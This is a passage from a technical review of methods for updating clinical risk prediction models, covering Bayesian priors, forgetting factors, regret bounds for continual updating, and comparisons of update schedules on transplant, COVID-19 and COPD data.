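where σ² is the variance of the estimate from new data, about 1/(n × p(1 − p)). Suppose 13% of patients have the event and τ is 0.2. With 100 patients, σ² is 0.088 and the new data get a weight of 0.31. With 1,000 patients, σ² is 0.0088 and the weight is 0.82. If the data suggest lowering the intercept by 0.5, the hospital lowers it by 0.16 in the first case and 0.41 in the second.

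During a fixed warm-up period, new data have a weight of 0, and the first unshrunk update then gives them a weight of 1. A prior raises the weight gradually instead. In this example, the weight reaches one half at 221 patients, which is also the break-even point for correcting a shift of 0.2 with an unshrunk intercept.

Before that point, a shrunken update can be better than either keeping the old intercept or adopting an unshrunk new one. If true shifts vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected squared error at 100 patients is 0.040 for the old intercept, 0.088 for the unshrunk one and 0.028 for the shrunken one. These figures depend on τ matching the real size of the shifts. A hospital still needs to wait for outcomes and check its data before the first update, because a prior does not correct mistakes in the records.

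### Choosing the strength of the prior

One way to set τ is to ask experts how far the outcome rate could plausibly have moved for patients with the same predictors. If they think it is unlikely to have changed by more than a factor of 2 in either direction, Steyerberg treats that range as a 95% interval and sets τ to log(2)/2, or 0.35. The table applies this to the intercept example, treating the factor as a change in the odds.

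| Largest plausible change in the odds | τ | Weight of new data, 100 patients | Weight, 1,000 patients | Patients needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 221 |
| 2 times | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 74 |
| 4 times | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 18 |

If several hospitals use the same model, the analyst can instead estimate τ from how much the intercept varies between hospitals. Steyerberg calls this the empirical Bayes approach.

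*A review of statistical updating methods for clinical prediction models* (Su, Jaki and colleagues, 2018) suggests shrinking new coefficients toward those of the original model according to the relative sizes of the old and new datasets. For the transplant model, with 2,853 original patients and 456 in a new quarter, the new data would get a weight of about 14%. This would suit coefficients that have not drifted, but it gives a patient from years ago the same weight as a recent one. A better prior variance would include both the estimation error in the old coefficients and an allowance for drift.

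The analyst can also use the new data to choose the penalty, but different methods can shrink the coefficients by different amounts. When Steyerberg used the western GUSTO-I patients to tune a ridge penalty that shrank coefficients toward their original values, the diabetes coefficient rose only from 0.07 to 0.10. The heuristic rule with the same target raised it to 0.27.

### Discounting old data

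In repeated Bayesian updating, the posterior from one update becomes the prior for the next. Without an adjustment, the prior narrows with each update until new data barely change the model. In the intercept example, τ starts at 0.2 and each quarter adds 456 new patients. After 24 quarterly updates, the next quarter's patients would get a weight of only about 4%.

A forgetting factor lets the model's coefficients keep changing as new data arrive. Before each update, the analyst divides the prior variance by a number slightly below 1. A factor of 0.9 increases the variance by 11%, so each earlier batch of data counts for 10% less than it did at the previous update. If all batches are equally informative, the weights eventually settle at the values below.

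| Forgetting factor | Weight of the newest batch | Total data in use, in batches | Updates needed to correct half of a sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 | 69 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 1 |

The amount of data a given factor keeps depends on the update interval. A factor of 0.99 eventually keeps the equivalent of about eight years of data with monthly updates, but only about three months with daily updates.

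Su and colleagues tested forgetting factors from 0.5 to 1 on UK heart surgery records. They updated EuroSCORE and its successor every month for 38 months, using 85,297 bypass patients, and tested the updated models on 42,649 later patients. Factors close to 0.99 gave the best ranking and calibration. With a factor of 0.99, the first month's data still had 69% of their original weight at the end. A factor of 0.5 did worse even though each month's data included about 60 deaths, probably because the model then depended on only about two months of data.

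The prior made little difference in such a large dataset. The original EuroSCORE had a calibration intercept of −1.06 on the later patients. Bayesian updating brought it to −0.05 and a full refit to −0.03, and both raised the c-statistic from 0.819 to 0.829. Re-estimating only the model's intercept brought the calibration intercept to −0.07.

### Bayesian updating when events are few

*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) used smaller datasets to compare updates to survival models, which predict the time until an event. These models have a baseline event rate instead of an intercept. Each predictor multiplies that rate by a hazard ratio, whose logarithm is the coefficient.

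The researchers simulated an original dataset of 10,000 people with four predictors: age, a biomarker, another illness and treatment. About 5% of people had the event each year. They then simulated five quarters of new data and tested each updated model on the following quarter. They repeated this 600 times for each of six scenarios, including a changing event rate, a rare risk factor and the arrival of a new treatment.

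The update data came in two kinds. One followed largely the same 10,000 people throughout, with about 125 events a quarter at the starting event rate. The other brought in 1,000 new people a month, many with only one or two months of follow-up by the end of the quarter, and so had only about 25 events a quarter.

Every update made calibration slightly worse than leaving the model alone when nothing had changed. When the event rate rose or fell, all the quarterly updates corrected most of the error and performed about equally well, so re-estimating the baseline rate was enough.

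Bayesian updating did clearly better when a new treatment arrived and events were few. In the hardest scenario, doctors gave the treatment first to older people and to the 5% of people who had another illness. Too few treated and untreated people with that illness had events, so a refit was possible in only 5% of the simulated datasets in the second quarter and 32% in the fourth. When a refit failed, the researchers kept the previous model. The table shows the average calibration intercepts for the last three quarters.

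| Quarterly update | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Fifth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Baseline rate only | −0.29 | −0.55 | −0.18 |
| Full refit | −0.45 | −0.85 | −0.76 |

Refitting also made hazard ratios change abruptly from one quarter to the next. The rare risk factor had a true coefficient of 0.80. Even with the larger update datasets, its refitted coefficients varied about twice as much between simulations as its Bayesian ones. The refitted coefficients averaged 0.73 to 0.75 over the four updates, and the Bayesian ones averaged 0.78 to 0.81. A doctor who saw the refitted model every quarter could easily mistake the abrupt changes in hazard ratios for changes in the disease.

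Two features of the simulation favoured Bayesian updating. Bayesian updating carried forward information from earlier quarters, while each refit used only the newest quarter's data. The simulated survival times also followed the distribution that the Bayesian model assumed.

### Mixed results on COVID-19 records

The same researchers then updated a model that predicts death from COVID-19 within 70 days, using records of one million adults in the United Kingdom. They fitted the original model to data from January to April 2020, updated it about every three months and tested each version on the next period. The table gives the c-statistic, then the calibration intercept.

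| Update | August–October 2020 | November 2020–January 2021 | February–April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92; −2.12 | 0.94; 0.56 | 0.91; −0.49 |
| Baseline rate only | 0.92; −0.79 | 0.94; 3.16 | 0.91; −0.66 |
| Full refit | 0.93; 0.30 | 0.91; −0.04 | 0.91; −1.10 |
| Bayesian | 0.76; 0.15 | 0.92; −0.01 | 0.90; −1.12 |

No method was best in every period. Re-estimating the baseline rate on the quiet months before November led the model to underpredict deaths in the winter wave by a factor of about 24. The refitted and Bayesian models were well calibrated that winter, perhaps because they also included local infection rates, which the original model lacked. In the final period, the original model had the best calibration.

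The c-statistic was 0.76 after the first Bayesian update because the prior values came from a model with a different assumption about the baseline rate. That model was a Cox model, which lets the rate vary over time. Its coefficients were poor prior values for the Bayesian model, which assumed a constant rate. Tanner and colleagues advise particular care with priors when the original data are unavailable. Each Bayesian update on this dataset took 12 to 24 hours to compute.

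### Borrowing from many past years

Some models have too many predictors for one year's data to support a reliable refit. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, present a method called ADAPT for this situation. Instead of pulling the new coefficients toward one old set, it uses a set from every past year:

1. Fit a separate model to each past year and to part of the current year's data.
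2. Form weighted mixtures of these sets of coefficients, and keep the mixtures that predict the rest of the current data well enough.
3. Treat the remaining mixtures as possible future versions of the relation between predictors and outcome. Choose the coefficients that do best in the least favourable of these futures.

The hospital needs only the coefficients from past years, so it does not have to keep or share the old patient records.

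Xiong and colleagues tested ADAPT on a model that predicts suicide attempts within a year, using 103 predictors from diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests, plus age, gender and race. The records came from patients with mental health diagnoses at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, and spanned a change in diagnostic coding and the start of the pandemic. The table shows the average c-statistic for patients from the same year as the training data, and the proportion of its advantage over chance that the model lost when its training data were eight years old.

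| Method | c-statistic, same year | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 7.7% |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 12.1% |
| TransGLM, which shrinks toward similar past years | 0.794 | 18.0% |
| Current year only | 0.763 | Over 17% |

ADAPT's coefficients for the ten most influential predictors also varied about half as much from year to year as those of the current-year model. When the researchers applied the Boston models to patients at Duke University's hospitals, ADAPT again had the highest c-statistic in the same year, 0.846 compared with 0.799 for the current-year model.

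These results concern only how well the model ranks patients by risk. The researchers sampled 20 patients without a suicide attempt for each one with an attempt, which changes the event rate, so a hospital would have to recalibrate the model before using its risk estimates. ADAPT assumes that future changes will resemble mixtures of past and current patterns. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would need other measures.

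### Shrinkage is least reliable in small samples

*Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance* (Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues, 2020) simulated new models in 60 settings, with 1,000 datasets in each. Shrinkage improved the calibration slope on average, but most methods also made the slope vary more between datasets.

The table shows one of the less favourable settings, with five unrelated predictors and an event rate of 50%. The figures measure how far the calibration slope typically was from 1 on a log scale, so 0 is ideal and 0.38 means the slope was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Firth's correction is a mild form of shrinkage that needs no tuning.

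| Events in the dataset | No shrinkage | Heuristic rule | Ridge penalty | Firth's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 2.23 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 1.39 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

With 15 or 25 events, the heuristic rule and the ridge penalty did worse than no shrinkage. In most other settings, shrinkage reduced the overall error.

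Most methods also tended to shrink least in the datasets that needed it most. The heuristic rule shrinks less when X² is higher, and chance raises X² when it exaggerates the effects of the predictors. The rule therefore hardly shrinks exaggerated effects, but further shrinks effects that chance has already weakened. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that shrinkage does not justify developing a model on a smaller sample.

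Their simulations shrank new models toward zero. An update instead shrinks toward the old coefficients, which are a more informative target, and shrinking too far does little harm if they are still nearly right. But a heuristic update still estimates the shrinkage factor s from noisy data. In the head injury example, with a true difference of 11 in the units used earlier, X² would typically fall between about 10 and 26, which puts s between about 0.3 and 0.7.

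A hospital with few events can avoid this problem by fixing τ before it sees the data. Firth's correction, which also needs no tuning, was the most stable method in the simulations. If the hospital has no good basis for choosing τ, it can update only the intercept until it has recorded more events.

### Abrupt change

A strong prior slows the response to a sudden change. In the intercept example, correcting half of a shift would take 221 patients with τ = 0.2 and about 3,500 with τ = 0.05. Even with forgetting, an established model updated quarterly with a factor of 0.9 would take almost two years to correct half of a sudden shift.

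One remedy is to shrink some parts of the model more than others. The heuristic rule leaves the intercept and common slope unshrunk and shrinks only the remaining differences between new and prior coefficients. Tanner and colleagues similarly gave the baseline rate a wide prior at every update and used informative priors for the existing coefficients. The model can then adjust quickly to a change in the outcome rate while individual coefficients change slowly.

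When the hospital knows what has changed, it can also widen the prior for just the affected coefficient, such as the kidney coefficient after a new treatment for kidney disease arrives. Widening every prior after each alarm would bring back the noise that shrinkage is supposed to control. The next section covers how to limit the harm from repeated Bayesian updates, which Feng and colleagues have studied.

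### A poor original model

Shrinking coefficients toward those of a poor model can preserve its mistakes. Steyerberg recommends updating only if the original developers used sound methods for their sample size, the predictors have plausible effects and the predictions are somewhat related to outcomes in the new patients. Otherwise, the hospital should treat the task as developing a new model.

Recalibrating the old model first gives some protection against shrinking toward unsuitable coefficients. If the old model was overfitted, its calibration slope will probably be below 1, and recalibration will reduce all its coefficients before they become the shrinkage target. If its predictions have no relation to the new outcomes, the slope will be close to 0, and shrinkage will move the new coefficients toward zero, as it would for a new model.

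Recalibration can't correct one bad coefficient among good ones, and the heuristic rule applies the same s to every coefficient. If only the kidney coefficient is wrong, the rule moves it too little and the others too much. An analyst with a clinical reason to distrust that coefficient can give it a wider prior than the rest. That decision should not depend on how far the coefficient moved in the refit, because chance alone could have moved it that far.

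## Bayesian updating after every patient, with limits on harm

A prior limits how far one update can move a model, but a hospital that updates after every patient makes thousands of updates, and their errors could add up. Feng and colleagues developed two Bayesian procedures for updating this often and proved an upper limit on the average harm each can do. The limit holds however the patient population changes, and even if the underlying model is poor.

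### A logistic layer on top of the model

The procedures keep the deployed model fixed and adjust its score, Z0, with a much smaller logistic regression. In its simplest form, this regression is the recalibration a + bZ0 from the first section, which leaves the score unchanged when a is 0 and b is 1. The hospital can also add predictors such as age, or a second score from a model that it keeps refitting. With a second score, the regression estimates how much weight to give the original model and the refitted one.

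Each patient goes through three steps:

1. The model produces a score, and the layer converts it to a risk.
2. The hospital observes the outcome.
3. Bayes' theorem combines the outcome with the current probability distribution for the layer's coefficients. The resulting posterior is the starting point for the next patient.

The first distribution is a Gaussian prior centred on the original model, so it pulls early estimates toward the original values. The 80-year-old emergency patient from the first section has a predicted risk of 11.9%. If the layer has only an intercept, with a prior standard deviation of 0.2, that patient's death raises the intercept by about 0.035, and an identical patient would next get a risk of 12.3%. If the patient survives, the intercept falls by about 0.005. These changes cancel on average as long as such patients die at the predicted rate.

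The reported risk is the average of the predictions from all coefficient values that are still plausible, weighted by their probability. This makes uncertain predictions less extreme. If a patient's log odds are estimated at −4 with a standard deviation of 1, the single best estimate gives a risk of 1.8%, but the average is 2.8%. In simulations of new models, *Progression to the mean* (2026) found that combining such averages with shrinkage priors made predictions more useful for clinical decisions, mainly when the development sample was small or medium-sized.

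### Two kinds of regret

In machine learning, "regret" is the extra loss from using one procedure instead of another. Feng and colleagues define two kinds, both measured in average log loss per patient:

- **Type I regret** is the loss of the updated model minus the loss of the locked model.
- **Type II regret** is the loss of the updated model minus the loss of the best sequence of updates in hindsight.

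Either counts as 0 if the difference is negative. The best sequence in hindsight is the one an analyst would choose for the layer's coefficients after seeing every outcome, if the coefficients could change only at certain dates. If they can't change at all, the comparison is with the best single set of coefficients.

The terms Type I and Type II regret come from hypothesis testing, with "keep the model" as the null hypothesis. Type I regret grows when a procedure changes a model it should have left alone, and Type II regret grows when it changes the model too slowly. Locking the model guarantees a Type I regret of 0 but gives no protection against drift.

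Faster updating usually lowers Type II regret and raises Type I regret, because drift and chance look the same at first. With a prior standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.2, the death in the example would raise the predicted risk for the next identical patient from 12% to 23%. That helps if risk really has doubled but does harm if the death was due to chance. Feng and colleagues therefore cap Type I regret and try to minimize Type II regret within that limit.

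### Why the added loss has a ceiling

A simpler case shows how a guarantee is possible without any assumption about the patients. Suppose a hospital averages the predictions of two models, the locked one and a rival, starting with equal weights. After each outcome, Bayes' theorem shifts weight toward the model that gave that outcome the higher probability. The mixture's probability for the whole series of outcomes is the average of the two models' probabilities, so it is at least half the locked model's. However bad the rival is, the mixture's total log loss can therefore exceed the locked model's by at most log 2, or 0.69, which over 500 patients is an average of 0.0014 per patient.

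The logistic layer averages over infinitely many versions of the model instead of two. Versions very close to the original predict almost as well as it does, and the prior gives them some weight. With more coefficients, a smaller share of the prior lies close to the original on all of them at once, which weakens the guarantee. For a layer with d coefficients, including the intercept, and T patients, the leading term of the limit on Type I regret is

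(d/T) × log(1 + T/d)

| Coefficients in the layer | 500 patients | 5,000 patients | 50,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (intercept and slope) | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| 12 (also ten predictors) | 0.090 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

These figures omit constants, so they show how the limit scales but are not exact guarantees. The fall in transplant mortality added about 0.007 to the locked model's loss, so a limit of 0.090 would allow far more harm than that drift caused.

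The logarithm reflects the large extra loss when the model has learned from only a few patients. As shown earlier, an ordinary refit on t patients adds about d/(2t) to the expected loss for the next one. Summed over T patients, this gives roughly (d/2) × log T. When T is 500, about half of that total comes from the first 22 patients.

Other methods can lose as much. Shamir (2020), in *Logistic Regression Regret*, proved that for any method, some sequence of patients makes its total loss about (d/2) × log T higher than that of the best fixed coefficients in hindsight, provided that d is small relative to T. A hospital can avoid this extra loss only by no longer trying to match those coefficients, for instance by locking the model.

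### Narrowing the prior

The full formula for the limit also contains the width of the prior. For a layer with only an intercept and a prior standard deviation of τ, it simplifies to

Type I regret ≤ log(1 + Tτ²/4) / (2T)

The limit approaches 0 as τ does, because the procedure becomes a locked model. The limit on Type II regret against the best fixed intercept is the same expression plus s²/(2τ²T), where s is the distance from the original intercept to the best one. This added term grows as the prior narrows. The table uses 500 patients and s = 0.35.

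| Prior standard deviation | Limit on Type I regret | Limit on Type II regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.049 |
| 0.20 | 0.0018 | 0.0049 |
| 0.35 | 0.0028 | 0.0038 |
| 0.69 | 0.0041 | 0.0044 |

The Type II limit is uninformative with the narrowest prior, because even a locked model would lose only about 0.007 at an event rate of 13%. The limit is lowest when the prior is about as wide as the actual shift. Widening the prior further weakens both guarantees.

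A hospital can use the formula in reverse, choosing the most harm it would accept and finding the widest prior that stays within that limit. Feng and colleagues set their priors so that the limit on Type I regret was 5% of the locked model's initial loss. They allowed 10% for the layer with 12 coefficients, because 5% would have required a very narrow prior.

### A variant that expects change

The basic procedure, Bayesian logistic revision (BLR), assumes that the right coefficients for the layer never change. Its posterior keeps narrowing, so after several thousand patients BLR hardly responds to new drift. The second procedure, MarBLR, assumes that the right coefficients move by a random step with probability α before each patient. Another setting, δ, determines the typical step size.

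A step multiplies the variance of the current distribution by 1 + δ². If α is 1, a step happens before every patient, which is equivalent to using a forgetting factor of 1/(1 + δ²). If α is smaller, MarBLR considers both a step and no step, and gives more weight to whichever better predicted the latest outcomes. It therefore discounts old data faster when there are signs of change. Feng describes an earlier study that used a similar method to track changes in the factors behind the choice between open and keyhole surgery for children with appendicitis.

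This flexibility adds a second term to the limit on Type I regret:

d × α × log(1 + δ²T/d)

The second term does not shrink as the number of patients, T, grows. The procedure assumes about αT changes, and each one is another chance to move away from the original model by fitting noise. The total potential harm from this term therefore grows at least as fast as T, so its average per patient does not fall. With two coefficients, α = 0.001 and δ² = 0.1, going from 500 patients to 5,000 lowers the first term from 0.022 to 0.003 but raises the second from 0.007 to 0.011.

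In return, MarBLR has a better guarantee against repeated drift. The limit on BLR's Type II regret includes a penalty for using the same coefficients in periods that needed different ones, and this penalty also does not shrink over time. According to Feng and colleagues, the best α is the number of real changes divided by the number of patients. A hospital that expects two changes in 5,000 patients would set α to 0.0004, but hospitals rarely have a good basis for such a forecast.

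### Simulations with 500 patients

Feng and colleagues tested BLR and MarBLR on simulated series of 500 patients, with 50 repeats of each. The underlying model was a gradient-boosted tree, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They compared both procedures with a locked model and with two other ways of updating the layer, Adam and cumulative refitting. Adam, an algorithm widely used to train neural networks, adjusts the coefficients slightly after each outcome in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Cumulative refitting re-estimates the coefficients from all the data so far, without a prior.

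The table shows results for the layer with 12 coefficients. The estimated calibration index measures the gap between predicted risks and a smooth curve fitted to the outcomes, and 0 is ideal.

| Method | Calibration index, one early shift | Log loss | Calibration index, repeated shifts | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 1.637 | 0.661 | 0.979 | 0.588 |
| Adam | 0.576 | 0.574 | 0.379 | 0.537 |
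| Cumulative refitting | 0.417 | 0.563 | 0.337 | 0.535 |
| BLR | 0.278 | 0.553 | 0.277 | 0.532 |
| MarBLR | 0.288 | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.532 |

BLR also raised the c-statistic from 0.767 to 0.800 after one early shift and from 0.803 to 0.819 under repeated shifts. MarBLR had no advantage over BLR, even under repeated shifts, and Feng and colleagues consider the simpler BLR sufficient in most settings.

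In another simulation, the layer only recalibrated the model, and the patients were split 20% to 80% between two groups. The locked model had a calibration index of 0.910 (the paper's abstract gives 0.828). BLR lowered it to 0.346 with one adjustment for everyone and to 0.265 with a separate adjustment for each group. The separate adjustments improved the index for the smaller group from 0.655 to 0.465 but worsened it for the larger group from 0.199 to 0.270. Overall log loss barely changed, so the extra coefficients did about as much harm as good.

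The third set of simulations combined the original model with one that was refitted continually. In one version, the refits became unreliable after patient 100, when they began to use only the latest 30 patients. Every method's predictions then got worse, but recovered as the layer shifted weight away from the refitted model. In another version, where the refits used all past data, cumulative refitting of the layer did as well as the Bayesian procedures and was slightly better calibrated. The abstract's statement that BLR and MarBLR "consistently outperformed" other online methods is therefore a little too strong.

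All of these simulations included drift, so the locked model was always out of date. They show that the procedures correct drift quickly, but they don't measure how much harm the procedures do when the original model is still right. The evidence for that case is the mathematical limit on harm.

### Eight years of COPD predictions

Feng and colleagues also applied the procedures to records of 108,002 admissions to University of California, San Francisco hospitals from 2012 to 2020. The model predicted whether a patient would be diagnosed with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), as happened in 2,756 of the admissions. They trained a gradient-boosted tree with 36 predictors on the first 2,500 admissions and recalibrated it on the next 1,000. To save computing time, they updated the layer after every ten admissions instead of after each one.

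| Method | c-statistic | Calibration index | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0.904 | 1.526 | 0.099 |
| Recalibration, BLR | 0.906 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| Recalibration, MarBLR | 0.907 | 0.450 | 0.079 |
| Original and refitted models combined, BLR | 0.924 | 0.429 | 0.071 |
| Original and refitted models combined, MarBLR | 0.925 | 0.482 | 0.072 |
| Refitted model alone | 0.924 | 0.657 | 0.078 |

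Recalibration mostly adjusted for a fall in the diagnosis rate. COPD was diagnosed in 5.2% of the admissions used for the first recalibration but only 2.5% of later admissions. MarBLR did better than BLR here, as expected when a rate keeps falling for years. Adding age, smoking history and COPD history to the layer made almost no difference.

The improvement in ranking came from the refitted model, which alone had a c-statistic of 0.924. The Bayesian layer improved calibration and lowered log loss. The locked model was also easy to beat because its training data included only 92 patients with COPD, while the refits used all the data available by then. A hospital whose original model was trained on a large dataset would probably gain less.

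### What the guarantee leaves out

The limit applies to the average over the whole period, and it is weak at the start. For the first 50 patients, its leading term with two coefficients is 0.13 per patient, about a third of the log loss of a model that gives everyone a risk of 13%. In the simulations, calibration was poor at first and improved as data accumulated, and under repeated shifts the updated models were briefly worse than the locked one. A warm-up period would keep the early predictions away from doctors.

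If updating has improved predictions for years, the updated model can later do worse than the locked one for a long time before the overall average shows any harm. This could happen with BLR after a temporary change, such as a pandemic, because its narrow posterior would return slowly to the original coefficients.

The average can also hide harm to a particular group. Feng and colleagues point out that a guarantee for each group requires a separate layer per group. With 500 patients split into groups of 100 and 400, and two coefficients per layer, the leading term is 0.079 for the smaller group and 0.027 for the larger.

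Updates with many coefficients get little protection. With 100 coefficients and 500 patients, the leading term is 0.36, almost the entire log loss of the model that predicts a 13% risk for every patient. The layer must also be able to return to the original model, so a hospital that adds a refitted model's score must keep the original score in the layer too.

The proof assumes that each outcome arrives before the next prediction. A hospital with ten admissions a day and a 30-day outcome would, at any time, have about 300 predictions whose outcomes were still unknown. Feng and colleagues extend the proof to batches, but that version scores the joint probability of all the outcomes in a batch, not each patient's risk separately. The proof also assumes an exact posterior, while their software approximates it.

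Finally, the hospital must measure outcomes without bias. If doctors recorded fewer COPD diagnoses although the disease was just as common, the procedure would lower everyone's predicted risk, and both kinds of regret would still look small. Waiting longer before using an outcome gives time to correct missed diagnoses, but it does not help when doctors' responses to the predictions change the outcomes.

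### Later tests and extensions

No published report appears to describe BLR or MarBLR in live clinical use. The closest later test is also retrospective. In *Comparing Predictive Performance of Time Invariant and Time Variant Clinical Prediction Models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2024) updated a model of death after heart surgery with every new patient at one Manchester hospital. They fitted it to 3,021 operations from 2009 to 2011, then tested it on 7,749 operations up to mid-2019. A forgetting factor of 0.9997 gave the model an effective sample size of about 3,300 patients.

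The Bayesian model had the highest c-statistic (0.778) over the test period. It was about as well calibrated as a model recalibrated once a year, and both were better calibrated than the locked model. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that yearly recalibration is probably enough for hospitals without the infrastructure for continuous updating. The study does not isolate the effect of updating after every patient, because the Bayesian model also changed individual coefficients and the yearly one did not.

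A limit on log loss does not directly guarantee good calibration, so other researchers have looked for stronger guarantees. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) updates an intercept and slope as data arrive, then adds a further correction for cases where no intercept and slope fit well. In *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) present an algorithm that keeps the average calibration error below ε, and the Brier score within ε² of the original model's, for any series of outcomes. It needs about 1/ε³ patients, and they prove that no algorithm can reduce that number by more than a constant factor.

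Ignoring constants, that means 8,000 patients for an error of 5 percentage points and a million for an error of 1 point. The algorithm's predictions are also partly random, so two identical patients could receive different risk estimates. A guarantee against every possible kind of drift is too demanding to be much use to a single hospital.

*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to study whether continually updated predictions help patients when those above a risk threshold receive an intervention. Researchers often compare patients just above a threshold with those just below it. That comparison normally assumes a fixed model and threshold, but when the model is continually updated, each patient's score depends partly on earlier patients' outcomes.

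Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues recalculate what each patient's score would have been under other versions of the model and threshold, and compare patients with similar sets of scores. In a simulated prevention programme with a changing threshold, they estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true figure of 24.7. They have tested the design only in simulations. A hospital using it would need to keep every version of its model and threshold.

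## How often to update, and on how much past data

Bayesian logistic revision changes a model after every patient, but the average harm it can do is bounded. Schnellinger and colleagues refitted their transplant model only four times a year, and its predictions became almost useless. The main difference was how much data each change was based on.

### Interval and window are separate settings

Many comparisons of update schedules change the update interval and the data window together. If a quarterly update uses three months of data and a yearly update uses twelve, the quarterly schedule may perform poorly because of its smaller window.

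Bayesian updating shows that the interval alone does not cause overfitting. Suppose the true coefficients stay fixed and a hospital updates its model every day for a year. Each day's posterior becomes the next day's prior, so the final result is

posterior ∝ prior × L₁ × L₂ × … × L₃₆₅

where L₁ is the likelihood of the first day's outcomes, and so on. The product of the daily likelihoods is the likelihood of the whole year's outcomes. A single update at the end of the year therefore gives exactly the same posterior.

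For example, if an intercept has a prior standard deviation of 0.2, and there are ten patients a day with an event rate of 13%, its standard deviation after a year is 0.048 whether it is updated daily or once at the end of the year. The schedules differ only in the predictions made during the year, which use data from earlier patients only if the model is updated daily. This is also true if each update is an ordinary refit on all the data so far.

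Frequent updating does harm when each update re-estimates many coefficients from a small window of past data. It also does harm when the hospital keeps choosing between candidate models, because each choice is another chance to pick one that performed well by chance.

A forgetting factor discounts old data at every update, so changing the update interval without adjusting the factor also changes how quickly old data lose weight. To keep that rate the same, a hospital that switches from quarterly to monthly updates would need to replace a factor of 0.9 with its cube root, about 0.965.

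### Old data against noisy data

A longer window reduces noise but makes the data older. On average, the data behind a prediction have an age of

outcome delay + (window + interval) / 2

The transplant registry illustrates the trade-off between the two errors. If mortality in the registry fell steadily, the log odds of death fell by about 0.08 a year. The table gives the expected extra log loss with quarterly updates, assuming that only the intercept drifts and that outcomes are known immediately.

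| Data window | New intercept: noise | New intercept: old data | New intercept: total | Full refit: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.0011 | 0.0000 | 0.0011 | 0.0165 |
| 2 quarters | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.0083 |
| 4 quarters | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0043 |
| 8 quarters | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.0025 |
| 16 quarters | 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0027 |

The best window is about a year for the intercept and two years or more for the refit. An analyst could use both windows, estimating the intercept from recent patients and the other coefficients from a longer period.

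With the window fixed, updating more often can only help, but the added benefit soon becomes very small. For an intercept estimated on four quarters of data, moving from yearly to quarterly updates lowers the extra loss from 0.0007 to 0.0004. Moving from quarterly to monthly updates lowers it by less than 0.0001.

### Five strategies on 10,948 lung transplants

Schnellinger and colleagues tested update frequency and the amount of past data separately. Using 10,948 transplants from 2010 to 2015, they compared five strategies for updating their original model: never updating, closed testing, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and a full refit. In one set of runs, they updated every 1, 2, 4 or 8 quarters, using all the data since the last update. In the other, they updated every quarter, using the latest 1, 2, 4 or 8 quarters of data. They tested each version on patients whose transplants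 came after those in its update data.

The table shows the calibration slope over all the later patients. Without any updates, it was 0.791.

| Update interval | Data window | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Closed testing | Full refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1 quarter | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.118 | 0.021 |
| 2 quarters | 2 quarters | 0.781 | 0.839 | 0.754 | 0.180 |
| 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 0.773 | 0.852 | 0.766 | 0.362 |
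| 4 quarters | 4 quarters | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.724 | 0.499 |
| 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 0.802 | 0.914 | 0.572 | 0.532 |
| 8 quarters | 8 quarters | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.577 | 0.570 |
| 1 quarter | 8 quarters | 0.803 | 0.917 | 0.635 | 0.761 |

Refitting the model every quarter on three months of data produced predictions that gave doctors almost no information about an individual patient's risk. According to the model's calibration line, about 13% of patients with a predicted risk of 5% died, as did about 14% of those with a predicted risk of 50%.

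Refitting worked better with more data and, for a window of a given length, with more frequent updates. With eight quarters of data, the slope was 0.570 when the researchers refitted the model every eight quarters and 0.761 when they refitted it every quarter. The pattern was the same for windows of two and four quarters. Part of the difference arises because a model refitted every eight quarters keeps its original coefficients for the first two years.

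Recalibration needed much less data, and waiting too long between updates was a bigger problem than using old data. The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, which adds up the gaps between predicted and observed deaths across groups of patients, was 291 for the locked model. Updating the intercept and slope every quarter reduced it to between 19 and 22, whatever the length of the data window, while updating them only every eight quarters left it at 59.

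### What the Brier scores add

The Brier scores were close together. The locked model and the quarterly refit on one quarter of data both scored 0.118. Quarterly recalibration scored 0.113 with every window. Closed testing scored 0.116 with one quarter of data and 0.114 on every other schedule. The refit's score improved to 0.114 with longer intervals and to 0.113 with quarterly refits on eight quarters of data.

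Giving every patient the actual average risk of 13.2% would have scored 0.115. The locked model did worse because it overestimated risk, and even the best updates did only slightly better because the model's predictors are weak. The locked model and the worst refit had equal scores but very different faults. The locked model still ranked patients as well as most of the updated models did, with a c-statistic of 0.603, while the c-statistic of the refit had fallen to 0.570.

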